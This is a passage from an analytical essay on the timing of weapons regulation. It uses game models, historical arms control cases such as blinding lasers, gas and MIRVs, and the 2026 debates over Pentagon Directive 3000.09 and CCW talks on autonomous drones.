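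| Trait | What Watts found | Drones that find their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a truly effective weapon | Useful where jamming stops piloted drones |
| Novelty | Mixed record | New, but close to existing drones |
| Deployment | Undeployed weapons are easier to restrict | A small share of drones in 2026 |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons are easier to restrict if doctors cannot treat the wounds | Ordinary blast wounds |
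| Disruptiveness | Weapons that upset the military order nearly always reach the battlefield | A threat to expensive tanks and aircraft |
| Notoriety | Public disgust makes limits easier | Wide unease, few publicly known deaths |

How widely a weapon is deployed bears most directly on when it can be regulated, but the evidence on its effect is modest. Watts calls undeployed weapons "somewhat tolerant" of rules and finds that widely deployed ones resist bans for long periods, though not forever.

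He also says there is only a tenuous link between a weapon not being deployed and states accepting rules on it, because states seldom build weapons that plainly violate the laws of war. A weapon may be both undeployed and easy to ban because it is cruel or not very useful. In that case, banning it early would have worked no better than banning it late, and comparing deployed with undeployed weapons exaggerates the value of acting early.

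Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most, and armed forces can often foresee it. His idea of effectiveness includes the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot. A drone that finishes its attack after a jammer cuts the radio link has this ability, and an officer who had watched jammers stop piloted drones could see its value before anyone built one. A government that foresees this value may refuse a ban as firmly before adoption as after it.

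Officers also sometimes underestimate a new technology's military value, which makes a rule against it easier to agree to but can make the rule harder to keep. Bradley Fiske, an American naval inventor, saw no military use for radio in 1904, so he would have thought he was giving up nothing by agreeing to ban it. Such a ban would probably not have lasted long after navies learned what radio could do.

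### Not knowing who will gain

Uncertainty can make agreement easier when no state knows whom a rule will favour. Suppose two rivals expect unrestricted use of a new weapon to bring the leader a gain *G* and the other side a loss *L*, and to cost each of them *c* for the competition itself. Under a ban, both get nothing and pay nothing. A state that puts its own chance of leading at *p* prefers the ban if

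*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* < 0, or *p* < (*L* + *c*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are both 10 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 0.6. Two states that each rate their chance at 0.5 will both prefer the ban. If trials then show one of them that its chance is 0.9, it expects to gain 6 without the ban and will refuse it. Two overconfident states that each rate their chance at 0.7 will also refuse it, although they cannot both be right.

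Daley (2026) makes a similar argument in *Proving the Negative* about an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. Such a deal is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If a lead could become permanent, the country ahead would have little reason to join.

Uncertainty can also make rules harder to adopt. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his traits to these weapons and found that resistance to rules outweighed tolerance, especially because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be. He thought states were unlikely to accept a treaty on autonomous weapons soon. A state that doesn't know how useful a weapon will be can keep its options open by refusing to sign.

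States find a rule more attractive when they don't know who will lead, but they have a reason to wait when they don't know how valuable the weapon will be. They are often unsure of both when a technology is new, which may help explain the mixed record Watts found for novel weapons. The best time for a treaty would be after states agree that the weapon matters but before any of them is confident of winning the race for it.

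### Writing the rule too soon

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, noted that more than eighty states met to discuss a ban on autonomous weapons little more than a year after a campaign group proposed one in a report. But nobody had offered a coherent definition of autonomy for the laws of war, so legal, ethical and political objections were confused with one another.

A poorly defined ban can cover too much or too little. A ban on every weapon that attacks without further human action would include the Phalanx, which protects sailors from missiles. A ban limited to weapons that identify targets with neural networks would miss the Harpy. Even the overall effect on civilians was disputed. According to the ICRC post, some advocates expected autonomous weapons to be more precise than human soldiers and less prone to deliberate violence.

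The New Republic's *Armed Robots* called a pre-emptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous" at a time when, by its account, deployment was far off and no country had publicly planned fully autonomous weapons designed to target people. The lack of such plans weakens the case for urgency, but it also means that states would have given up less by accepting a ban then than they would now.

Drafters can reduce the risk by writing rules that do not depend on a particular technology, as the Illinois legislature did when it regulated face data instead of the software that reads it. An equivalent rule for weapons would require human control over attacks. It would still apply if the algorithm changed, but it leaves open how much control is enough. An officer who approves one Maven detection after another without pausing might comply with the rule without exercising the control it was meant to ensure.

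Early rules may also bind only states that never wanted the weapon. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with limits on such weapons than with a ban. The ICRC post argues that a ban would still do much to stigmatise the weapons without the United States and Russia.

The history of other weapons gives some reason to doubt that stigma would be enough. Watts reports that the United States, Russia and China, which have invested most in landmines and cluster munitions, have resisted bans on both despite growing stigma. Stigma may still influence smaller armies, and companies that need the public's good opinion.

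### Enough inspection, but not too much

Even states that want a rule need to know whether their rivals are obeying it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help a rival to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough.

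In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out the model's discount on later payoffs, the two can keep a deal without inspections if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

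*S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* here is how much more the arming state gets if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose through discovery, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 0.5. The expected profit from cheating is 3.5. If spies and satellites detect 20% of failed attempts, the expected loss is 2.8, so the state cheats. If they detect 40%, the expected loss is 4.6, so the state complies. Inspectors might provide the extra detection, but they could also learn where the state's defences are weak. If the rival then prefers attacking to keeping the deal, it will break the deal.

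Coe and Vaynman examine the problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which rivals could count by spying. Most American and Soviet deals also covered arms that each side could monitor from outside.

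Limits on software are hard to verify. From the outside, a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. An inspector would have to examine and test the program, and would learn which vehicles it recognises and which disguises fool it. Developers in Ukraine retrain their models often, so the inspector's findings might hold only until the next update.

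Better monitoring technology does not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as AI and small satellites can improve espionage as well as the checking of agreements. Daley describes a possible cycle in which a state that fears spying shares less data, its rival responds to the gaps by demanding more access, and the demand increases the fear.

Daley considers large computing clusters the best candidate for monitoring because their chips and power supply are visible. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Daley therefore proposes "filterability", meaning that inspectors would receive proof of compliance separated from all other information, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

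Limits on large training runs would also fail to cover much military and surveillance AI. The V2U drone apparently runs a free model on a small computer, and most police face searches don't need anything close to a frontier model.

The trade-off also affects timing. Before a system is first fielded, outsiders have little to observe except laboratories, where the secrets are. Once fighting starts, wreckage can provide evidence without inspections, as V2U drones without modems did in Ukraine.

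Rules inside one country are easier to check. A legislature can order its own police to record every face search, and a watchdog can read the records, as New York's did, without giving a military rival access to them.

### Just before use, and after harm

The ICRC post argues that states are most likely to agree on rules when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent, a narrower window than the whole period before adoption. Before then, officials dismiss the danger as science fiction, as many did with blinding lasers, and after first use the leading armies have an advantage to protect. The window may be very short for software, because an update can let a piloted drone choose targets, with no visibly new weapon to alarm diplomats.

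Visible harm can create a second chance to regulate a weapon after it has been adopted. Watts found that campaigners can make even effective, widely deployed weapons easier to restrict by making them notorious over time. His examples are landmines and cluster munitions, and the campaigns against both began around 1970 and took decades. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen lists waiting for a first catastrophe with AI weapons among governments' options. Under that option, the catastrophe would happen before governments acted, and the weapons would become more entrenched in the meantime.

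Harm from AI may also be less likely to lead to a rule than harm from landmines. According to the ICRC post, nobody has suggested that autonomous weapons injure people in a distinctive way. Somebody must also trace the harm to the software before it can prompt a rule. Investigators did this for the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, but not for the US strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

Early talks can be useful even if they fail, because negotiators will already have debated a definition they can use when a scandal creates the will to regulate.

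### When the argument holds

The case for regulating a technology before it is adopted is strong when four conditions all hold. The table compares San Francisco's ban on city use of face recognition with a possible treaty on drones that find their own targets.

| Condition | Face recognition, San Francisco, 2019 | Drones that find their own targets, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can finish before routine use | Yes | Doubtful |
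| Drafters can foresee the main harm | Yes, wrongful suspicion and tracking | Partly, since effects on civilians are disputed |
| Users can do without it, or cannot tell who will gain | Yes, police did not yet rely on it | No, in a war with heavy jamming |
| Others can check compliance safely | Mostly, though police can ask neighbouring forces to search | Seldom, except from wreckage |

Some of these conditions are easier to replace than others. If drafters cannot foresee the harm, they can set a date for revising the rule. If a treaty will take too long, governments can begin with national laws or a common policy among allies. It is much harder to compensate when everyone can already see a weapon's military value. In that case, Watts's history supports limiting how forces use the weapon, because states have sometimes accepted such limits on widely deployed weapons that they refused to ban.

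## What earlier weapons rules show about timing

Governments have restricted some weapons before armies relied on them and others long afterwards, which allows a rough test of the claim that early rules work best. The ten cases below include two early rules that failed and one weapon that negotiators did not restrict. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu law codes to a 2011 nuclear treaty, including nine of these ten cases. For each case, the capability date is when someone first showed that the weapon, or the technology behind it, worked.

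| Weapon and date of rule | Capability date | First use in war | Who joined | Did the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles from balloons, 1899 | 1849 | 1849 | Most great powers in 1899, fewer in 1907 | No |
| Gas shells, 1899 | About 1914 | 1914 | Main European powers, but not the US | No |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | About 1960 | None | More than 110 states | Yes |
| Environmental modification, 1976 | 1946 | 1967 | Fewer than 80 states | Yes |
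| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Early 1980s | None confirmed | 109 states | Yes |
| Use of gas, 1925 | About 1914 | 1914 | Most states, but the US only in 1975 | Mostly |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | 1945 | 1945 | Nearly all states | Mostly |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | About 1914 | 1914 | Nearly all states | Mostly |
| Antipersonnel landmines, 1997 | 1860s | 1860s | 164 states by 2022, but not the US, Russia or China | Mostly, among members |
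| Multiple-warhead missiles, no rule | 1968 | None (deployed 1970) | – | – |

### Four early rules

In 1899 states meeting in The Hague banned the dropping of projectiles from balloons for five years. Austrian forces had sent unmanned balloons with bombs over Venice half a century earlier, to little effect, and the delegates feared what better aircraft might do to undefended cities. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, after the Wright brothers had flown, but Germany, France and Russia did not join it. A separate 1907 rule forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", but in the first weeks of the First World War a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

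The 1899 conference also banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, which no army yet had in service. The main European powers accepted the ban, but the United States refused. Germany fired gas shells at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops in January 1915, without effect. At Ypres that April, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. The drafters had banned the only means of delivery they foresaw. Britain copied the German method within months, and soon both sides were firing gas shells.

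Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse partly to ignorance of what gas could do. By the spring of 1915 each side wanted to break the stalemate in the trenches, and nobody yet knew that gas would not do it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first.

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted much longer. President Lyndon Johnson pushed the Outer Space Treaty through in 1966 despite resistance from the military, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history drawn from American archives. The military gave up little, because ground-launched missiles could reach the same targets. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could put such weapons in orbit at the time, and each could watch the other's launches. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which would break the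 treaty if Russia placed it in orbit.

The treaty on environmental modification came after a small-scale use. American aircraft seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia between 1967 and 1972 to prolong the rains. In 1972 the US government renounced the hostile use of the environment, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1976. It bans techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", so it might not cover a few extra weeks of rain. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaty a success and think environmental weapons would undoubtedly have had military value. But that value is hypothetical, since nobody has shown a reliable way to steer a storm or set off an earthquake, and states lose little by giving up weapons they cannot build.

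### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of an early ban that worked. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal, on the grounds that they cause unnecessary suffering. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, reports that a few states that wanted such weapons opposed the resolution and most of the others showed little interest. Sweden met the same indifference at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987.

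Britain put a laser on some of its warships in the early 1980s. According to Doswald-Beck, it was the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that countries had been working on battlefield laser weapons for at least twenty years, but it believed that none had fielded them in significant numbers. This delay suggests that armies were not eager to have them.

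The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding laser weapons between 1989 and 1991. Specialists in lasers and eye injuries studied what a beam does to the retina. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because states that opposed a rule argued that being blinded was better than being killed. At the last meeting, lawyers and officials disagreed on whether existing law already banned these weapons, but most wanted a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add rules on particular weapons.

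The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came from a conference that France requested in 1993 to review the CCW's rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the plans left room for a new protocol. Most governments did not want lasers to distract them from mines, but support for a laser protocol still grew, and by January 1995 the United States was the only state in the preparatory talks to oppose one outright. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that the US delegation had said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference was likely to require consensus, so one objection could block the ban.

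That spring, the Chinese arms maker Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in the Philippines and listed injuring an enemy's eyes among its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy its own, the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to jam optical equipment, but the Army said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer regard the weapon as a distant prospect and could see that many armies would soon own one.

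Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry, on 31 July. The Pentagon reviewed its policy. On 31 August it approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and supported negotiations on a ban. On 5 October the Army received orders to stop the programme, and on 13 October the conference adopted the protocol.

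The protocol keeps several exceptions:

- It bans a laser only if permanent blinding is one of the combat functions it was specifically designed for.
- It protects the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, so armies may still use lasers against optical sights.
- It excuses blindness that results incidentally from range-finders and other legitimate lasers. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who used these would face war crimes charges.
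- It forbids states to use or transfer the weapons but does not forbid them to make them. Ten states wanted a ban on production, and four objected that it would require verification that they had no time to negotiate.

Doswald-Beck argues that a soldier who fires a laser at someone's binoculars would still break the rule, because the beam blinds the person holding them without affecting the binoculars. Humanitarian groups thought the exceptions undermined the ban. But governments went further than the text required. The United States cancelled a laser that it could have defended as a weapon against optics, and Norinco appeared to withdraw its product.

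The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) took effect on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), and its treaty record lists 109 parties. Scharre and Lamberth found that no army had fielded the weapons, though many could make them. The law review article *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls the protocol the first time in more than 100 years that states had banned the use of a specific weapon before its wide deployment. That overlooks the 1899 declaration on gas, which also came before the weapon was widely deployed but failed to prevent its use.

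Delegates to the same conference had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which were in use all over the world. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, records that they finished only the protocol on blinding lasers, which armies did not yet have. The comparison is unusually direct because the same governments negotiated the rules on both weapons under the same procedure. But the weapons also differed in usefulness, because armies planned their defences around mines, while a soldier with a rifle had little need of a blinding laser.

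### A poor model for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite the laser protocol as proof that states can act in advance. The legal scholar Crootof called the protocol a "poor precedent" in the title of a 2015 essay. According to Scharre and Lamberth's summary of her work, she identifies eight factors that influence whether a weapons ban succeeds, and lasers differ from autonomous weapons on several of them.

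A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Autonomous drones cause no injury as distinctive as the permanent blindness caused by blinding lasers. Whether a drone can tell soldiers from civilians depends on its software and on where people use it. States also resist giving up a weapon when nothing else can do the same job. An army without blinding lasers can still use rifles, or lasers that dazzle for a few seconds, but it has fewer substitutes for drones that work under jamming.

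The laser protocol is also narrow. Its drafters could define a weapon by the injury its designers intended, whereas designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Scharre and Lamberth draw a more hopeful lesson. They think rules on new weapons are more likely to last if they address the weapon's purpose, because technical details change. A rule against drones designed to hunt people would follow that advice, but it would be harder to apply than the laser ban because the same recognition software can search for trucks one week and soldiers the next.

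### Rules that came after use

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their possession, and many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. The main powers of the Second World War held large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and by 1939 generals knew that it would provoke retaliation and have little effect on the outcome. Generals had lacked this experience in 1915, and it made the rule easier to keep.

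The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned development, production and stockpiling, 78 years after Ypres. International inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks by 2022. Syria used gas against its own people both before and after it joined the convention.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. The five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, while every other member agreed to renounce a weapon it had not built. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed countries within a few decades. There are now nine, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed, and North Korea, which left. The treaty came late for the five original nuclear states, but it worked best as an early rule for countries that had not yet built the weapon.

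Landmines are the clearest example of a widely used weapon that states later banned. States first tried to regulate where armies laid them through a 1980 CCW protocol, an effort Scharre and Lamberth call a miserable failure. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Because any state could block a ban within the CCW, campaign groups then persuaded governments to negotiate outside it. In 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty, and its members have since destroyed more than 53 million mines.

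Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many members may have felt they were giving up weapons they were not using anyway. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led its neighbours to reconsider, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving.

### The missiles that negotiators left alone

The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to stop multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, before either had deployed them. MIRVs let one missile send each of several warheads to a different target. President Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which more warheads could overwhelm.

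The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, so a ban on missiles with several warheads had to be verified without inspectors. Satellites and radar could observe test flights, but once a tested missile stood in its silo, nobody outside could tell whether it held one warhead or several. A ban could therefore be verified only if it began before either side had tested enough to rely on the weapon.

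In January 1967, before the first MIRV flight, the US State Department proposed a ban on testing new weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, insisted on inspections. The first test took place on 16 August 1968, and a few days later the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia ended plans for arms talks that autumn. Raymond Garthoff, a US official who worked on the negotiations, believes President Johnson would have been ready to propose a complete ban.

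Richard Nixon succeeded Johnson in January 1969. By June the United States had carried out only seven MIRV tests and had scheduled 21 more for the next twelve months. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no additional launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency warned that the large Soviet SS-9 missile might carry eight warheads by 1978.

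400 missiles × 8 warheads = 3,200 warheads

That would have been about three for each of America's 1,054 land-based missiles. Smith argued that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to offer the plan. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the American delegation had no authority to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

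Congress wanted restraint, so in April 1970 the White House proposed a ban. Kieninger shows that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, designed the offer for the Soviet Union to refuse. It prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspections. The Soviet counter-proposal prohibited production and deployment, allowed testing, and required no inspections. Each proposal suited the side that made it, since the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviets had not begun. A presidential advisory committee under the lawyer John McCloy told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. By that summer the United States had completed its tests, so a ban on testing alone would have preserved its lead, and Moscow would no longer accept one.

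The United States and the Soviet Union signed the interim agreement known as SALT I in May 1972. It limited the United States to 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union to 2,347, but did not limit the number of warheads on each launcher. The White House estimated that American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. At the same summit, the two countries' leaders also signed a treaty banning space-based missile defences and other types that did not yet exist, according to the National Security Archive. Negotiators could therefore write rules for future weapons when both governments wanted them.

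The American lead was short. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called such an approach "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, they added 12,000 warheads to their arsenals in the decade after SALT I.

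Kissinger later said he wished he had thought the consequences through more carefully. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, doubts this regret in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), because everyone involved could foresee the consequences. He thinks verification was an excuse and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted a free hand. MIRVs were also a cheap answer to the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was producing each year. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have got the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then won Soviet agreement.

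A ban could have been verified from roughly the first test in August 1968 to the end of American testing in the summer of 1970, but there is no evidence that both governments would have signed one. They held no formal talks for the first 15 months of that period. When it began, the programme was already three years old and the armed services were defending it.

Later treaties reduced warhead numbers, and the United States cut its Minuteman III missiles from three warheads to one. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports. The US Air Force says it can put several warheads back on each missile if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

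### Usefulness, verification and timing

Scharre and Lamberth explain success by whether states want a rule and whether they can make it work. They call the first desirability. It weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, whether because of the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians or the risk of upsetting the balance of power. Feasibility depends on four things:

- whether the rule draws a clear line
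- whether armies can obey it in practice
- whether states can see if others are obeying it
- how many countries need to agree

"No gas" was a clear rule, and commanders could follow it by keeping the shells locked away. The rules on submarines between the wars were impractical to follow. They required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get its crew to safety, but a submarine on the surface was easy to ram and had no room for the crew.

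Of the 44 attempts on their list, 28 had at least some success. Six failed outright, three produced short-lived rules, three produced rules that later collapsed, and one had mixed results. The outcome of three ancient rules is unknown. Legal status seems to have made little difference, since states broke binding treaties and kept some informal understandings. Fear that an enemy would respond in kind mattered more.

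Scharre and Lamberth, like Collingridge, see both an advantage and a drawback in regulating early. A new weapon has no internal lobby to defend it yet, but drafters must guess how the technology will develop.

The nine rules in the table do not show an advantage to acting early. Three of the five early rules held, compared with all four later ones, if "mostly" counts as holding. Such a small difference could easily be chance. If the two failures had fallen at random among the nine rules, both would have been early 28% of the time (10 of 36 possible combinations). The choice of cases also makes the later rules look more successful. The submarine rules of the 1930s and the 1980 landmine protocol both came after wide use and failed. Including them would lower the later rules' score to four out of six, close to the early rules' three out of five.

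Military usefulness separates the rules that held from those that failed better than timing does. Armies expected little from nuclear weapons in orbit, weapons made from the weather and blinding lasers, and they had learned by 1925 that gas rarely decided battles. All five rules on these weapons held, three of them early and two late. Rules failed or were never agreed when weapons seemed more useful. Bombing from the air became more valuable as aircraft improved, gas seemed as if it might end the stalemate of 1915, and MIRVs were too attractive to restrict at all. Most members followed the late rules on mines and nuclear weapons, but many of the states that valued those weapons most stayed outside the treaties or kept the weapons.

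This explanation is partly circular, because historians judge a weapon's usefulness after they know whether armies gave it up. Gas, for example, would have seemed promising in 1915 and disappointing in 1939, though it had not become less deadly.

Verification explains less on its own. The rules on lasers, environmental weapons and the use of gas all held without inspectors. A ban on MIRV tests could have been verified by satellite alone, but it never came into being. Inspection seems to matter most where a state would gain a lot by cheating in secret, as with nuclear weapons, though the evidence for this is thin. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two other major arms agreements since 1945 that had them, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe,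 which has collapsed.

Timing still mattered in two of the cases. Waiting helped with gas, because experience showed armies how little they would lose by giving it up. With MIRVs, however, waiting ruled out a simple ban, because the tests that would have revealed a violation were already over. Software that lets a drone choose its target is more like MIRVs, and harder to monitor in one respect, because developers can test it on a computer, out of view of satellites.

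The 44 cases are also not independent. The ban on cluster munitions drew on the campaign against landmines, and the rules on gas drew on an ancient aversion to poison, so one old taboo may account for several successes. The catalogue counts SALT I as a success because it limited launchers, but omits MIRVs, which the treaty did not cover. Because the catalogue includes only attempts at arms control, it leaves out every weapon that nobody tried to restrict. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception. A proper test of timing would need all the important weapons introduced since 1899, and the success rate would probably be far lower than 28 in 44.

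## Present attempts at rules for military AI

The United States had a rule on autonomous weapons before it had a modern military AI programme. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, a few weeks after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest and more than four years before the order that created Project Maven. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the risk of accidental attacks. Its drafters knew homing missiles and defensive guns such as the Phalanx, and neural networks had little influence on it.

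### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires the Pentagon to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials decide what level is appropriate. Weapons must also pass realistic tests and a legal review, but the directive does not ban any weapon.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development begins and again before it is fielded. Weapons that attack only the targets a person has selected are exempt, so the last-stretch guidance now common on Ukrainian drones would not need this approval. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, such as the Phalanx, are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

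The 2012 text had a ten-year limit. Kathleen Hicks signed a revised version on 25 January 2023, when the 18th Airborne Corps was already sending targets to Ukraine with Maven's help and ChatGPT had been out for eight weeks. The revision changed little. It kept the wording on human judgement, added the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and extended the exemption for defensive systems to systems that protect unmanned vehicles.

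This rule could come so early because one department wrote it for itself, and the same department can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons and to review such guidance every year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. In late July Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* over what the update should contain, because officials and experts could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

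Meanwhile, the organisation around these weapons is growing. Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set deadlines for the next steps. A new command brings staff, a budget and officers whose careers depend on it, so any stricter version of the directive will face more resistance inside the Pentagon than the first did.

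It is hard to say how much the directive has restrained anyone. The Pentagon does not publish which weapons have gone through senior review, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever refused one. Developers may also have avoided the review by keeping a person in the loop, which would be a success for the rule.

### Thirteen years in Geneva

In November 2013, a year after the directive, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. No army had yet shown a weapon that recognised its targets with deep learning. Informal meetings started in 2014, and a formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. At their 2021 review conference, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

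Drones that searched for their own targets were already flying in Ukraine when the experts agreed on a text in September 2026. According to Anews, the text set out elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal status. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. That requirement was the only provision that would clearly have applied to a system like Maven.

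The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Support for a treaty was broad. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed an October resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke up for a treaty during the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November.

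The supporters did not all want the same thing. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a treaty within a year. The ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. China and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to, although both have a strong interest in the weapons. China has long favoured a ban on a narrow class, roughly weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that change their own behaviour. Such a ban would not cover most drones, so it would restrict China little.

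Supporters' reasons have changed less than the weapons have. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when, and they argue that this makes it hard to protect civilians and to hold a person responsible. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get hold of such weapons. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) before the conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to open negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice".

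Opponents answer that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and are sufficient. The United States has also argued, in a 2018 paper for the talks and since then, that automation can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want fewer restrictions.

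Russia delayed the conference on its first day by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates spent the rest of the week on a single sentence. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how that sentence changed.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
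| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
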